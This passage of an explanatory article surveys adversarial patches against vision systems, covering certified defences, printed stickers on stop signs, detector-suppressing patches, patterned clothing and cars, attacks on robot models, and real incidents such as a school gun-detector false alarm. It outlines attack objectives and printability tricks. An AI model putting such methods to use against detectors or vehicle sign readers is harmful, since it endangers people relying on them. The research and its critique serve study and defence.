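| PatchCURE, a fast version | 76.3% | 47.1% | 182 |
| ViP (voting) | 75.8% | 40.4% | 0.8 |
| PatchGuard (small regions) | 54.6% | 26.0% | 177 |
| Clipped BagNet (capped evidence) | 49.5% | 7.1% | 182 |

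The fast version of PatchCURE is nearly as quick as the undefended transformer, but its accuracy on clean pictures is about 6 points lower, and its certified accuracy 14.5 points lower, than those of the most robust version.

### Certified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports a certified accuracy of 75.5% on ImageNet for a 2% patch, and an accuracy of 84.5% on clean pictures. That would be a large improvement on PatchCleanser, and CertMask needs only one round of masking. In the main tests, six different masks cover each possible patch. If the classifier gives the same label under every mask, CertMask returns that label. If the labels disagree, it returns the one that appears exactly six times, or the most common label if none does.

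The paper's four theorems are about how many masks cover a patch. None proves that this rule picks the correct label when an attacker has planned for it. Suppose the six masks that hide the patch give "banana" and all the others give "toaster". The rule correctly returns "banana". But if the attacker adjusts the patch so that one more masked picture gives "banana", that label appears seven times and the rule returns "toaster". Making a real patch do this may be hard, but a certificate has to rule it out, as the proof for PatchCleanser does.

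CertMask's 75.5% is also close to the 74.3% that Xiang and colleagues reported for an easier task with the same patch size. The defence they tested only has to raise an alarm when it detects a patch, not recover the correct label. CertMask's figure is therefore probably not comparable with PatchCleanser's 62.1%.

*MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of PatchCURE that certified 53.4% of ImageNet images against a patch covering 2% of the image, and a voting defence that certified 41.2%. Its own method certified 39.5%. None of these exceeds PatchCleanser's result from 2021, and Saha and colleagues' improved training raised that result only to 63.1%.

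PatchCleanser's certificates are for clean test pictures with known labels. MRCert was designed for users, who have new pictures that may already contain a patch. A user of PatchCleanser could check whether the answers under all pairs of masks match the answer without masks. But Zhou and his co-authors prove that if the clean picture would have earned a certificate, a patched version that fools the undefended classifier can't pass this check, because hiding the patch changes the answer. PatchCleanser may still return the correct label for the patched picture, but it can't confirm that the label is safe.

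MRCert uses up to four masks at once to confirm some of these labels. In a test on 500 attacked ImageNet pictures, it correctly certified 24.8% of those on which a patch covering 2% of the picture had fooled the classifier, while the PatchCURE version certified none. But MRCert returned the correct label for only 49.0% of the attacked pictures, compared with 62.2% for PatchCURE. It also assumes that each picture contains at most one patch.

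### What a certificate leaves out

A certificate only applies to patches up to the size the defender chose. The toaster sticker had to cover about 10% of the picture to work reliably, far more than the usual 1% to 3% in these tests. A defender can prepare larger masks, but they hide more of the object. PatchCleanser's certified accuracy was 46.1% for a patch covering 8% of the picture and 20.5% for one covering 25%. For a patch the size of the toaster sticker, it would probably be around 40%.

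Defending against several patches or unusual shapes also requires a new set of masks. On 500 test pictures, PatchCleanser certified 63.2% against one patch covering 2% of the picture, but only 45.8% against two patches covering 1% each. Guarding against two patches requires the classifier to be right under every combination of up to four masks, which is about 66,700 checks for a set of 36. When Xiang and colleagues allowed any rectangle covering up to 1% of the picture instead of only a square, certified accuracy fell from 68.2% to 49.8%.

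A certificate also does not help with ordinary photographs that the model mislabels without any patch. PatchCleanser could not certify 37.9% of ImageNet pictures against a patch covering 2% of the image. It mislabelled about 16% of all the pictures even without a patch, and labelled another 22% correctly but could not prove them safe.

The guarantee also covers small written words, because the proof doesn't depend on what the patch contains. If a classifier passes the test on a photograph of an apple, a small "iPod" label can't change its answer. But many of the signs that chatbots followed were on objects filling 5% to 13% of the picture. PatchCleanser also has to check whether answers match, which is simple for labels from a fixed list but not for sentences, because two correct descriptions of a picture may use different words. The guarantee therefore doesn't directly apply to chatbots.

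Patterns that cover a whole object are the hardest case for masking. A mask large enough to hide a patterned coat also hides most of the person wearing it, so the classifier has little left to recognise.

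## Physical tests with printed patterns, cars and robots

PatchCleanser's proof covers every possible pattern, including those no printer could produce. Attackers outside the laboratory have fewer options because they must put an object in front of a camera and hope the camera captures enough of the pattern.

### Between the printer and the camera

Printing changes the colours. Ink cannot reproduce everything a screen can show, and the camera then alters the printed colours again. Sharif and colleagues (2016), who made the patterned glasses in *Accessorize to a Crime*, added a penalty for unprintable colours to their loss. For a pixel of colour $c$, the penalty is

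$$\prod_{q \in Q} |c - q|$$

where $Q$ is a set of colours that the printer can produce. If $c$ matches one of them, that factor is zero and so is the penalty. A second penalty discouraged sharp differences between neighbouring pixels, because cameras blur fine detail.

Distance removes detail too. An object of width $W$ at distance $Z$ appears $fW/Z$ pixels wide, where $f$ depends on the camera. If $f$ is 1,000, a stop sign 75 centimetres wide spans 150 pixels at 5 metres but 15 pixels at 50 metres. At that distance, a sticker a fifth as wide as the sign spans 3 pixels, too few to show much of a pattern. The sign also looks half as wide when seen from 60 degrees to one side.

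A print reflects whatever light falls on it, so its pixel values in a photo differ between sun and shade. Attackers prepare for such changes by averaging over simulated distortions when they design the pattern, as the makers of the 3D-printed turtle did.

### Glasses, a baseball and a stop sign

Sharif and colleagues printed their patterns, attached them to spectacle frames and wore the frames in front of a camera. They had full access to the face-recognition networks. Three people each tried to pass as a specific other person, once against a network trained to recognize 10 people and once against one trained to recognize 143. In four of these six tests, the network identified the wearer as the chosen person in about 88% to 100% of the pictures. In the other two, the rate was only 16%. Avoiding recognition was easier, and worked in at least 80% of the pictures in every test. The tests took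 place indoors in steady light, and three wearers are too few to show how well such glasses would work for other people.

The turtle had to work from many more viewpoints, and Inception v3 labelled it "rifle" in 82 of 100 photographs. Athalye and colleagues also printed a baseball designed to be classified as an espresso. Inception v3 labelled it "espresso" in 59 of 100 photographs, gave another wrong label in 31, and recognised the baseball in 10. Results for one printed object therefore do not reliably predict results for another.

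In the best-known physical attack, Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on a real stop sign to make a network classify it as a 45 mph speed limit sign (*Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, 2018). The attack worked in all the photographs taken from fixed positions and in 84.8% of the frames sampled from a video shot in a moving car.

The experiment involved no car's software, though people often describe it as an attack on self-driving cars. Eykholt and colleagues trained the network themselves, had full access to it, and gave it pictures already cropped to the sign. A car's software first has to find the sign in the scene, and it receives many images of the sign as the car approaches.

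### A patch that makes a detector miss other objects

Brown and colleagues predicted that an object detector would draw a "toaster" box around their sticker and leave the other boxes alone. Lee and Kolter (2019), in *On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection*, made a patch that removes the other boxes, even those around objects it doesn't touch.

They attacked YOLOv3, which divides a picture into a grid and has each cell propose boxes. Each box comes with a score for whether it contains an object at all, and a score for every label. The patch $p$ solves

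$$p^{*} = \arg\max_{p}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y,\,t}\Big[L\big(f(A(p, x, t)),\, y\big)\Big]$$

where $f$ is the detector and $y$ lists the correct boxes and labels for the picture $x$. The program pastes in the patch as for the toaster sticker, except that the random changes $t$ also include brightness. The loss $L$ is highest when the detector misses every real object, so the program learns a patch that has this effect.

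An earlier attack, DPatch, trained its patch towards a chosen output in which the patch was the only object. Lee and Kolter suspect that this made the grid cell containing the patch dominate the loss. The detector could then report the patch and still detect the other objects, and they observed that it often did. This is similar to what Brown and colleagues had predicted for their sticker. Their prediction was reasonable for a patch trained to produce a particular label, but it doesn't hold for one trained to suppress all other detections.

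The table shows mean average precision, which rises when a detector finds the real objects and falls when it draws false boxes. A perfect detector scores 100%. The first column includes almost every box YOLOv3 proposed, and the second includes only those with a confidence of at least 50%, the usual setting for live video.

| Patch | Almost all boxes | Boxes with at least 50% confidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
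| None | 55.4% | 40.9% |
| DPatch, ordinary pixel values | 39.6% | 26.8% |
| Lee and Kolter, ordinary pixel values | 13.8% | 7.2% |
| DPatch, any numbers allowed | 9.2% | 4.9% |
| Lee and Kolter, any numbers allowed | 0.25% | 0.05% |

The last two rows come from an easier test, with patches of a fixed size in a fixed corner and values that no printer can produce. The patches with ordinary values appeared anywhere in the picture and covered about 4% to 8% of it. Lee and Kolter conclude that their patch takes YOLOv3 from 55.4% to a single digit, but this compares a figure from the first column with one from the second. Within each column, the printable patch removes about three quarters to four fifths of the score, which is still a severe effect. (YOLOv3 also had trouble with real toasters. At the 50% setting, its average precision for them was zero without any patch.)

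Lee and Kolter printed the patch on ordinary paper and held it up to a webcam in natural light. It made YOLOv3 miss objects in the scene, including moving ones, but they don't report how many times it worked. The patch was less effective on distant objects. When it was off to one side, they had to enlarge it to hide them, and it still failed on those that YOLOv3 had detected most confidently. They suggest that a sign on a pavement could hide pedestrians and other cars from a self-driving car. The webcam test only weakly supports this, because they had computed the patch using the same detector they tested it on, and most objects are much farther from a car's camera than they were from the webcam.

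### Four car models on a parking roof

Many new cars have a camera that reads traffic signs and shows them to the driver. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) found evidence of such cameras for 13 of the 15 best-selling brands in the United States. Earlier researchers had mostly tested their attacks on public detectors, and none had tested more than one car model. Wang and colleagues borrowed or rented four models from 2023 and 2024 and agreed with the manufacturers not to say which was which.

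Wang and colleagues chose three published attacks that use stickers to make a detector miss a sign altogether. All three had already worked on detectors other than the one used to compute them. The original code was not public, so they rebuilt the attacks with advice from the inventors. Under the original test conditions, the rebuilt versions succeeded 60.5%, 84.5% and 98.7% of the time, compared with 63.5%, 60.5% and 98.8% in the original papers. Weak copies are therefore unlikely to explain the results on the cars.

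The tests took place on an empty parking roof on sunny afternoons. Each car started about 50 metres away and drove past the sign at 5 mph, three times for each set of stickers. An attack succeeded if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it. One car could recognise stop signs, two could recognise speed limits and one could recognise both, giving five pairs of car and sign. The team computed each of the three attacks on two public detectors, for a total of 5 × 3 × 2 = 30 combinations. Without stickers, the cars displayed the correct sign every time.

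| Attack | Success on unfamiliar detectors in the original paper | Combinations that worked on the cars |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RP2 (by Eykholt's group) | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |
| All three | 51.6% on average | 2 of 30 (6.7%) |

The attack with the best record on public detectors failed on every car, although its inventors had reported success against one unnamed model. The other two attacks each worked once, both times on the stop sign and on the same car. That car missed the sign in all three runs, yet it read the speed limit correctly under all six sets of stickers. A car on sale can therefore be completely vulnerable to a particular sticker, but success on one car is weak evidence that an attack will work on another car, or even on another sign.

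The drop from 51.6% to 6.7% somewhat overstates the difference, because the original papers mostly counted single video frames in which the detector missed the sign, whereas Wang and colleagues counted whole approaches. They also ran each combination only three times, and an attack that works 63% of the time would fail all three runs about one time in twenty. But the 28 unsuccessful combinations add up to 84 runs without a success, which would be very unlikely if the attacks typically worked about half the time.

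The cars drove slowly in good light, so the figures may not hold at normal speeds or at dusk. A faster car's camera captures fewer images of the sign, which could help the attacker. Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to "at least 33.2%" of the sign-reading systems sold in the United States in 2023. That figure counts every car sold by five brands, but they tested only one model from each of four brands. The true share could be much lower if a brand uses different systems in different models.

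### The cars' memory of signs

One possible reason for the failures, according to Wang and colleagues, is how the cars store what they detect. They parked each car in front of a sign for 1 or 3 seconds, hid the sign for up to a minute, and then drove past where it had been. Three of the four cars kept the sign in memory every time until they had passed that spot, whereas ordinary object tracking drops an object after about 3 seconds.

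For a car with such a memory, hiding a sign requires success at every moment when the car could detect it. Let $q_i$ be the probability that the attack succeeds at moment $i$, and suppose there are $m$ independent moments. The chance of hiding the sign throughout the approach is

$$P_{\text{hide}} = q_1 \times q_2 \times \dots \times q_m$$

For a false sign, one success is enough, because the car then remembers a sign that isn't there:

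$$P_{\text{false}} = 1 - (1-q_1)(1-q_2)\cdots(1-q_m)$$

An attack that hides a sign with probability 0.9 at each of ten moments hides it throughout with probability $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%. An attack that creates a false sign with the same probability at each moment succeeds at least once with probability $1 - 0.1^{10}$, or 99.99999999%. Even with a probability of only 0.1 at each moment, the false sign appears at least once in about 65% of approaches.

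The ten moments were only an illustration. Wang and colleagues use two to five, because the cars could memorise a sign within a second and a sign is usually visible to a driver for at least a few seconds. With five moments and a 50% chance of success at each, a hiding attack works 3% of the time and a false sign appears 97% of the time. Scoring by the share of successful frames would give both attacks 50%.

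By the same arithmetic, an average over distances can mislead. On the detector it was computed for, RP2 hid a stop sign almost always beyond 20 metres but only 10% of the time between 5 and 10 metres, for an average of 57%. Wang and colleagues then calculated its success rate over a whole approach, averaged over several speeds and memory times, and got 6.6%. SIB had no distance range with such a low success rate, and its figure fell from 87% to 45%.

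These calculations assume that the moments are independent, which is doubtful. The sticker, the light and the detector stay the same during an approach, so an attack that works at one moment is more likely to work at the next. If the outcomes at all ten moments were identical, the 35% would rise to 90%. The car tests also suggest that the outcomes are strongly linked, since every combination either worked all three times or failed all three times. If the moments were independent and the probabilities moderate, some combinations should have given mixed results.

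Memory also can't fully explain the cars' resistance. The one car that forgot signs immediately still resisted all six attacks, and both successful attacks were on a car that remembers signs. The cars may use detectors that differ a lot from the public ones. The scoring may also have mattered, if an attack counted as failed when the car displayed the stop sign even briefly.

The higher risk from false signs is also a prediction, because Wang and colleagues tested only hiding attacks on the four cars. Using public detectors, they estimated that a false-sign attack called SIB would succeed in 64% of approaches on an unfamiliar detector, compared with 12% for hiding a sign. An earlier group had tried false signs on a real car, but only on one Tesla model.

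### Patterned clothes

People have also printed patterns on clothes to hide from cameras that detect people. An early T-shirt had a colourful rectangle from the upper chest to above the waist. In physical tests, it hid its wearer 52% to 63% of the time, depending on the training method, according to Biometric Update's *Researchers look for biometric systems' blind spots*.

The arithmetic of the traffic signs applies here too, because a surveillance system may need only one good frame to register a person. A shirt that works in 60% of frames would have a 0.6% chance of hiding its wearer in all of ten independent frames. Neighbouring frames are not independent, so the real chance is higher, but the per-frame rate still overstates how useful the shirt is. *Physically Realistic Sequence-Level Adversarial Clothing* (2025) addresses this by simulating how cloth moves on a walking person and adjusting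 the pattern to work throughout the walk. The study reports that real garments made this way remained effective under natural movement and lighting.

Fabric is harder to test than a flat sticker because it folds differently on every body. *Ethical Testing in the Real World* (2020), a review of physical tests, criticises several studies for doing too little physical testing or for describing their tests too vaguely for anyone to repeat. In one of these studies, Thys and colleagues mainly pasted patches into existing photographs. They then ran a real-world test, but it is unclear who took part and how the researchers controlled it. According to VentureBeat's *Study finds that few researchers thoroughly test adversarial attacks on surveillance AI* (2020), the review also found that clothing studies rarely varied the wearers' height and weight or how they wore the clothes. A success rate from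 one or two wearers may therefore not apply to other people.

### The patterned Toyota

In the most publicised recent test, Bill Swearingen, the founder of a cybersecurity firm, and the video producers Donut Media wrapped a 2009 Toyota Yaris in a pattern from his project noRecognition and drove it past a Flock camera. Flock sells American police departments cameras that photograph passing vehicles and compare their licence plates with databases. In August 2026 Swearingen announced that the pattern had defeated the camera. "We proved it was effective," he said, as quoted in TechSpot's *A cybersecurity researcher covered a Toyota in an AI-generated pattern* (2026).

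The claim was that the camera recorded the car but the camera's software did not detect it. Cluley's *An "invisible" car?* (2026) reported the test as a success and said the pattern covered the body but not the number plate. Carscoops' *A Hacker Wrapped A Toyota* was more careful, noting that there had been only one test and that the video was not yet out.

The video, released around the start of September, made the result look weaker. Carscoops' *You Can Hide From Flock's Cameras* (2026) reports that the camera was more than 90% confident that the unwrapped Yaris was a vehicle. Swearingen said the camera saves a photograph only when its confidence is above 75%. With the body wrapped, the camera still detected the car, and at some moments the pattern seemed to have no effect. The camera failed to trigger only after the team also covered the windows, which blocked part of the driver's view.

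Covering the windows adds more of the pattern, but it also hides one of the features that make a car look like a car. The obvious control is the same Yaris covered in plain vinyl, windows included, but none of these reports mentions one. They also omit how many times the car drove past and how many times the camera missed it. Neither Cluley's article nor the two from Carscoops includes a reply from Flock.

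Swearingen also says he has run about 31 million tests and his patterns defeat all 11 open-source detection programs he tried, including software used in systems associated with Flock. The patterns may not defeat Flock's cameras, since a company can retrain an open-source program on its own pictures. According to a hobbyist's summary, hamradio.my's *DarkCogswell* (2026), the 11 programs are five detectors of people, four detectors of faces and two face-recognition networks. If so, none of the tests on them measured how well a pattern hides a car.

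According to the same summary, patterned garments in simulation hid people from a detector taken from a commercial camera in 148 of 240 tests, or 61.7%. The project compares each pattern with a plain black garment that covers the same area, which is the right control. But the summary doesn't give the black garment's score against that detector, so the 61.7% doesn't show how much the pattern itself contributed. In June 2026 Swearingen was still testing by swapping patterns into pictures of people, and testing printed fabric with real cameras was a goal, according to Startland News' *No Recognition* (2026).

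Swearingen keeps his strongest patterns offline so that camera makers can't train against them, Cluley reports. That is sensible, but it also prevents outsiders from checking the patterns. He also has a commercial interest in the outcome, because his crowdfunding campaign for patterned clothing had raised more than $130,000 by the end of August, according to Shared Security Podcast's *Could a Pattern on Your Clothing Fool Facial Recognition?*. The Yaris test shows at best that one heavily covered car escaped one camera, not whether the computed pattern was necessary.

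### Robots that act on what they see

Some robots run on vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. A patch in the camera's view can therefore change what the robot does as well as what it reports. *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2024) describes patches computed for this purpose, which in the worst case lowered the robot's success rate on a set of tasks to zero.

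That figure comes from simulated tasks. Making a robot fail, like an untargeted attack, is also easier than steering its arm along a chosen path, because almost any sufficiently wrong movement will spoil the task. *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025) deals with robots whose model the attacker can't inspect, and reports that patches computed on one model also disrupted others, in simulation and on real machines.

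A robot arm may be an easier physical target than a car. Its camera often stays at about the same distance from the same table, under indoor light, so a patch on the table can remain large and clearly visible for the whole task. But the robot takes a new picture after every movement, so it may recover from a single mistake if the patch slips out of view.

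## Reports from systems in use and surveys of the people who run them

On the evening of 20 October 2025, the gun-detection system at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, flagged 16-year-old Taki Allen as possibly holding a gun. He had a bag of Doritos and was waiting outside with three other teenagers for a ride home from football practice. Nobody was trying to fool the cameras. About twenty minutes later, police officers arrived with guns drawn, handcuffed the four and searched them, but found no weapon.

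Most errors by products in use leave little public record beyond a screenshot. In this case, the school district published a timeline, the state's inspector general for education investigated, and the four students sued in November 2026.

### What set off the alert

The system, Omnilert Gun Detect, searches video from a school's existing cameras for objects that look like firearms. The software estimates how likely it is that an object is a gun, and if the estimate is above a set threshold, Omnilert's monitoring staff look at the pictures and decide whether to forward them to the school (Matthews, 2026, *What is Omnilalert?*). The district's safety staff then validate or cancel the alert, and notify the police only if they validate it (Baltimore County Public Schools, 2025, *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update*).

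The inspector general disputed the usual description of the error, that the system mistook a bag of crisps for a gun. The Banner, a local news outlet, reported that investigators attributed the alert to the movement, position and angle of Allen's hand. He was holding something near his hip that stuck out slightly beyond his fingers. An Omnilert spokesperson instead blamed the lighting on the bag and other problems with the image. These explanations could both be right, since a shiny object half hidden in a hand gives a detector little information. Running the software again on the same frames with the bag painted out would show how much the bag mattered, but neither account mentions such a test.

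This error was also less absurd than labeling a banana a toaster. Omnilert's monitoring staff looked at the pictures and forwarded them. Three officials then looked at them and decided within two minutes that there was no threat. When police showed Allen the image, he disagreed that the bag looked like a gun.

### A cancelled alert that kept going

The district's timeline is short:

- **7:04 p.m.** Omnilert sends the alert.
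- **7:05 to 7:06 p.m.** Two school safety officials and a police representative review it and cancel it.
- **7:17 p.m.** The principal reports the alert to the school resource officer, a police officer assigned to the school. Because it is after hours, the officer calls the local precinct.
- **7:23 p.m.** The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon.

The students' complaint differs slightly and puts the police at the school by 7:21, according to Raw Story's *Cops swarmed teens with guns drawn* (2026).

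Fifteen people received the alert, ten of them from the police department. The principal was among those meant to receive it only for information. She opened the link in a text message, watched the video and enlarged the image. The inspector general found that anyone who zoomed in on a phone could miss the cancellation notice. The principal told investigators that she noticed it only after the police had cleared the school grounds. The district said all principals had received training on the system before it went live, but the inspector general could not confirm this because nobody supplied attendance records.

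The incident required both the software's mistake and the lost cancellation. The checking procedure caught the mistake quickly, and if the cancellation had reached the principal, the error would have taken up only two minutes of three officials' time. The officers were responding to a report of a person with a weapon, which sounds far more certain than an unconfirmed computer alert.

### The replies and the lawsuit

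Omnilert said that its system "functioned as intended", a phrase that Branch (2025) quotes with some anger in *Handcuffed for Eating Doritos*. The company argues that the software is supposed to pass possible threats to people, and that it did so. This is a fair account of the software, but Omnilert also sells the human monitoring that should have stopped the alert before it reached the school.

The district said the inspector general's report confirmed its own review. It accepted the recommendations to reconsider how many people receive alerts, use Omnilert's app instead of text messages, and train staff and police twice a year. It told WMAR that it had already retrained all administrators in November 2025 (*State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*).

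The students sued Omnilert, the county, the school board, and individual school and police officials on 17 November 2026. They want damages and a court order barring the county and its schools from using such systems until they have proper procedures for checking alerts and passing on cancellations, according to their lawyers (Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, *Omnilert*). They allege that the principal sent a screenshot of the alert to the resource officer more than ten minutes after the cancellation, without checking whether the alert was still active. They also allege that an officer at the scene told them "AI is not the best", and that the principal later texted colleagues about the bag of chips in a message with four laughing emojis. No court has ruled on these claims. Omnilert, the police and the district declined to comment on the suit.

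### Seven false alarms a day

A gun detector can be very accurate and still be wrong nearly every time it raises an alarm, because guns in schools are rare. Suppose, with invented figures, that a district's software makes 70,000 judgements a day about whether an object is a gun, and raises a false alarm in one out of 10,000. That is seven false alarms a day, or 1,260 over a school year of 180 days. If one person brings a real gun that year and the software catches it, only one of the year's 1,261 alarms is real.

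The general formula is

$$\Pr(\text{gun} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{s\,p}{s\,p + f\,(1-p)}$$

where $p$ is the share of judgements in which there really is a gun, $s$ is the chance that the software catches it, and $f$ is the false-alarm rate. Here $p$ is one in 12.6 million, $s$ is 1 and $f$ is one in 10,000, which gives 0.08%. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 12.6 million.

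The inspector general found that Omnilert's monitoring service filtered out 96% of the objects that the software flagged. Of the alerts that reached the district between November 2023 and November 2025, fewer than 1% required a call to the police. So of every 10,000 objects flagged, about 400 reached the district and fewer than four led to a police call.

The students infer from this in their complaint that more than 99% of the alerts were false positives. Matthews points out that this goes too far, because some alerts were for replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look. A detector that flags a realistic toy gun has arguably worked correctly, even if nobody needs to call the police. The figures therefore measure how often an alert led to a police call, but the software's error rate remains unknown.

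According to Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *Lawyers’ Committee Files Lawsuit on Behalf of Black Students Detained and Searched* (2026), Omnilert's software gave the Kenwood alert a 90% probability of a gun. That number is doubtful, because a figure that is accurate in testing can be badly misleading in a school, where guns are much rarer. Suppose a company tests its detector on a collection in which half of the pictures show guns, and nine out of ten pictures scored at 90% really do. The evidence behind that score multiplies the odds of a gun by nine, from even odds to 9 to 1. In a school where one object in 10,000 is a gun, the same evidence gives odds of 9 to 9,999, or a probability of about 0.09%. Omnilert may calculate its percentage in some other way, but a principal who reads "90%" on a phone will probably take it to mean a 90% chance of a gun.

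Human review greatly reduces the number of false alarms. If reviewers dismiss 96% of the 1,260 false alarms in the invented example, about 50 remain, or one to two per school week. But reviewers who see that many false alarms for every real gun may start to dismiss alerts too quickly, including the real one.

Raising the threshold would also cut false alarms, but the software would then miss more guns. Omnilert also faces a lawsuit over an alleged miss. In January 2025, a student shot and killed another student at Antioch High School in Nashville, Tennessee. A student injured in the attack sued in May 2026, alleging that Omnilert's software was running and failed to detect the handgun before the first shots. The plaintiff also alleges that the company did not adequately disclose how much detection depends on camera placement, lighting, distance and how visible the weapon is. No court has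 ruled on those claims either.

### Gorillas and a thermometer

In June 2015, the software engineer Jacky Alciné found that Google Photos had sorted pictures of him and a friend, both Black, into an album called "Gorillas". Google apologised and promised a fix. For Wired's *When It Comes to Gorillas, Google Photos Remains Blind*, Simonite (2018) tested the fix with tens of thousands of pictures, many of animals. The app found pandas and poodles, but searches for "gorilla", "chimpanzee" and "monkey" returned nothing. Google confirmed that it had removed "gorilla" from the labels and the search terms. Grant and Hill (2023) reported much the same in The New York Times article *Google's Photo App Still Can't Find Gorillas*.

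Removing the "gorilla" label ensures that the system can't apply it to a person again. That may well be the right choice when the harm of such an insult is so much greater than the benefit of finding gorilla pictures. But it doesn't show whether the underlying classifier got any better at telling people from apes.

The second Google case is closer to the one at Kenwood. In *Google apologizes after its Vision AI produced racist results*, Kayser-Bril (2020) of AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin research group, described two pictures of people holding the hand-held thermometers that became common in the pandemic. Google's Vision service, which companies pay to label their images, returned "gun" for a picture with a dark-skinned person and "electronic device" for one with a light-skinned person. Because the two pictures could differ in many other ways, a follow-up test used a single picture of a dark-skinned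 hand holding a thermometer. Adding a pale overlay to the hand removed "gun" from the labels.

Google called the result unacceptable and changed the confidence scores for its firearm labels. It also said it had found no evidence of systematic bias, and that thermometers and other objects had been mislabelled as firearms across a range of skin tones. The edited picture shows that changing the colour of a hand can change the label of the object in it, but one picture can't settle whether the bias is systematic.

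That matters for the Kenwood investigation, in which the inspector general concluded that Omnilert "did not show any bias" because the software detects objects and does not take race or gender into account. Allen's grandfather, Lamont Davis, was not persuaded, and the argument is weak whether or not Omnilert is biased. Google's service was not used to classify race either. A detector could raise more false alarms about dark-skinned hands because the training pictures contained fewer of them holding harmless things, or because a dark object stands out less against dark skin. One incident cannot show whether this happens, but it could be tested by filming people with different skin tones holding the same objects in the same light and counting the false alarms.

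All of these cases became public because somebody noticed an offensive or frightening error and complained. Harmless errors, such as a thermometer labelled "camera", tend to go unreported. Incident reports are good evidence of what an error can lead to and how a company responds, but they can't be used to calculate an error rate, because nobody knows how many pictures the same software labelled correctly.

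### Phishers who blur the logo

None of these errors involved an attacker. The best direct evidence on whether criminals use the computed patterns that researchers have studied since 2013 comes from phishing, in which a criminal copies a bank's or company's login page to steal passwords. Some security companies use image classifiers to catch such pages by their appearance, so phishers have a motive to fool a classifier and many chances to try.

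In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2023), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues from academia and industry examined 100 phishing pages that had got past an image-based detector of this kind. The tricks were mostly simple. Phishers had blurred, cropped or stretched the company's logo, written its name in a different style, or put a pattern behind it. Anyone can do this in a basic image editor, without computing gradients or having access to the detector.

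Simple tricks make sense for a phisher. The page only has to look right to a hurried person, so the change can be visible. Any label other than "fake bank page" will do, and an untargeted attack like this is much easier than a targeted one. Ordinary blur and cropping already cause classifier errors, so the phisher would gain little by computing a pattern.

The study is good evidence that simple tricks are common and effective, but weaker evidence that nobody uses anything cleverer. Its sample contains only pages that one detector missed. People judged the tricks by eye, and a logo with a faint computed change would look ordinary to them. Even if none of 100 randomly chosen pages had used a computed pattern, the true share could still be as high as about 3%.

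Other known attacks on image software follow the same pattern. In the 2000s, spammers put their text into pictures so that filters could not read it, then added random specks once filters could read text in pictures. ATLAS, a public collection of attacks on AI systems kept by the American non-profit research organisation MITRE, includes two frauds against face recognition. In China, two criminals fed videos made from bought photographs into a tax office's identity check. In the United States, a man claimed unemployment benefits in other people's names using forged driving licences with photographs of himself in various wigs. The face-matching software may have made no mistake in his case, because the selfie and the licence showed the same man.

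### What practitioners say

A threat model is a set of assumptions about an attacker's knowledge, abilities and goals. For *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2024), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry about how their organisations use it, then checked whether the threat models for the six most studied kinds of attack held there. Every threat model applied to some of the organisations, but researchers often assumed the attacker had access to information that companies seldom give out. The white-box toaster sticker is an example, since its makers had all five networks on their own computers.

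The survey measures how much opportunity attackers have, not how often they use it. An earlier survey by much the same group, *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2023), covered attacks that 139 practitioners had experienced or feared. Their worries included unreliable decisions, leaked business information and bias deliberately introduced into a model. For *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020), Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues interviewed people at 28 organisations, 25 of which said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems. The attack they mentioned most often was poisoning, in which someone corrupts the data a model learns from.

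Those answers fit the phishing evidence, in that most practitioners worry about something other than computed changes to pictures. But the surveys cover AI of every kind, and many respondents run no image classifier. People who answer a survey on AI security may also be unusually interested in the subject. The 25 organisations without proper tools may have missed attacks and so been unable to report them.

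### Is the threat realistic?

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues argue in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) that most studies of faint changes to images don't correspond to any real security problem. Someone who wants a car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over, which requires no knowledge of the car's software and also works against human drivers.

In *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023) reviewed reports of real-world attacks and found limited evidence that they happen. They argue that most organisations are either unlikely to face such an attack or have a better defence outside the model, so the benefits of a hardened network don't justify the lower accuracy that usually comes with it. A bank, for example, can ask for a second form of identification rather than try to build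 a face recogniser that nobody can fool. They accept that some organisations need robust models.

This is a strong argument about what to spend money on today, but it depends on the attacker having an easier option. Knocking over a sign is conspicuous, and the next driver may report it. A patch can be useful to someone who needs the software to fail while people nearby see nothing wrong, or at least nothing worth reporting. It can also be useful to someone trying to get a banned picture past an automatic filter, because the picture has to stay recognisable to the people it is meant for. Such filters also let the attacker try an unlimited number of times for free.

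There appears to be no confirmed case of a criminal using a computed patch against a system in use. How much that means depends on how likely each case would be to come to light. If a fraction $r$ of attacks became public and there had been $N$ of them, the chance of an empty record would be

$$(1-r)^N$$

If there had been 50 attacks, each with a 1% chance of becoming public, the chance that none would be publicly known is about 60%. If each had a 20% chance, it falls to about 1 in 70,000. The lack of known cases is therefore strong evidence against widespread use only if attacks tend to be discovered and reported.

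The lack of reported attacks may not mean that attacks are rare. A fooled classifier returns an ordinary label without raising an alarm, companies have little to gain from announcing that a sticker fooled their product, and a faint change to an image leaves nothing for an investigator to see. For printed patches, the lack of reports is slightly stronger evidence that attacks are rare, since the attacker has to carry a conspicuous object past people and cameras and may leave it behind. Attackers also have good reason to choose other methods against cars, because most published stickers failed on the models tested. But reports may become more common now that members of the public can buy clothes with computed patterns and wear them in front of any camera.
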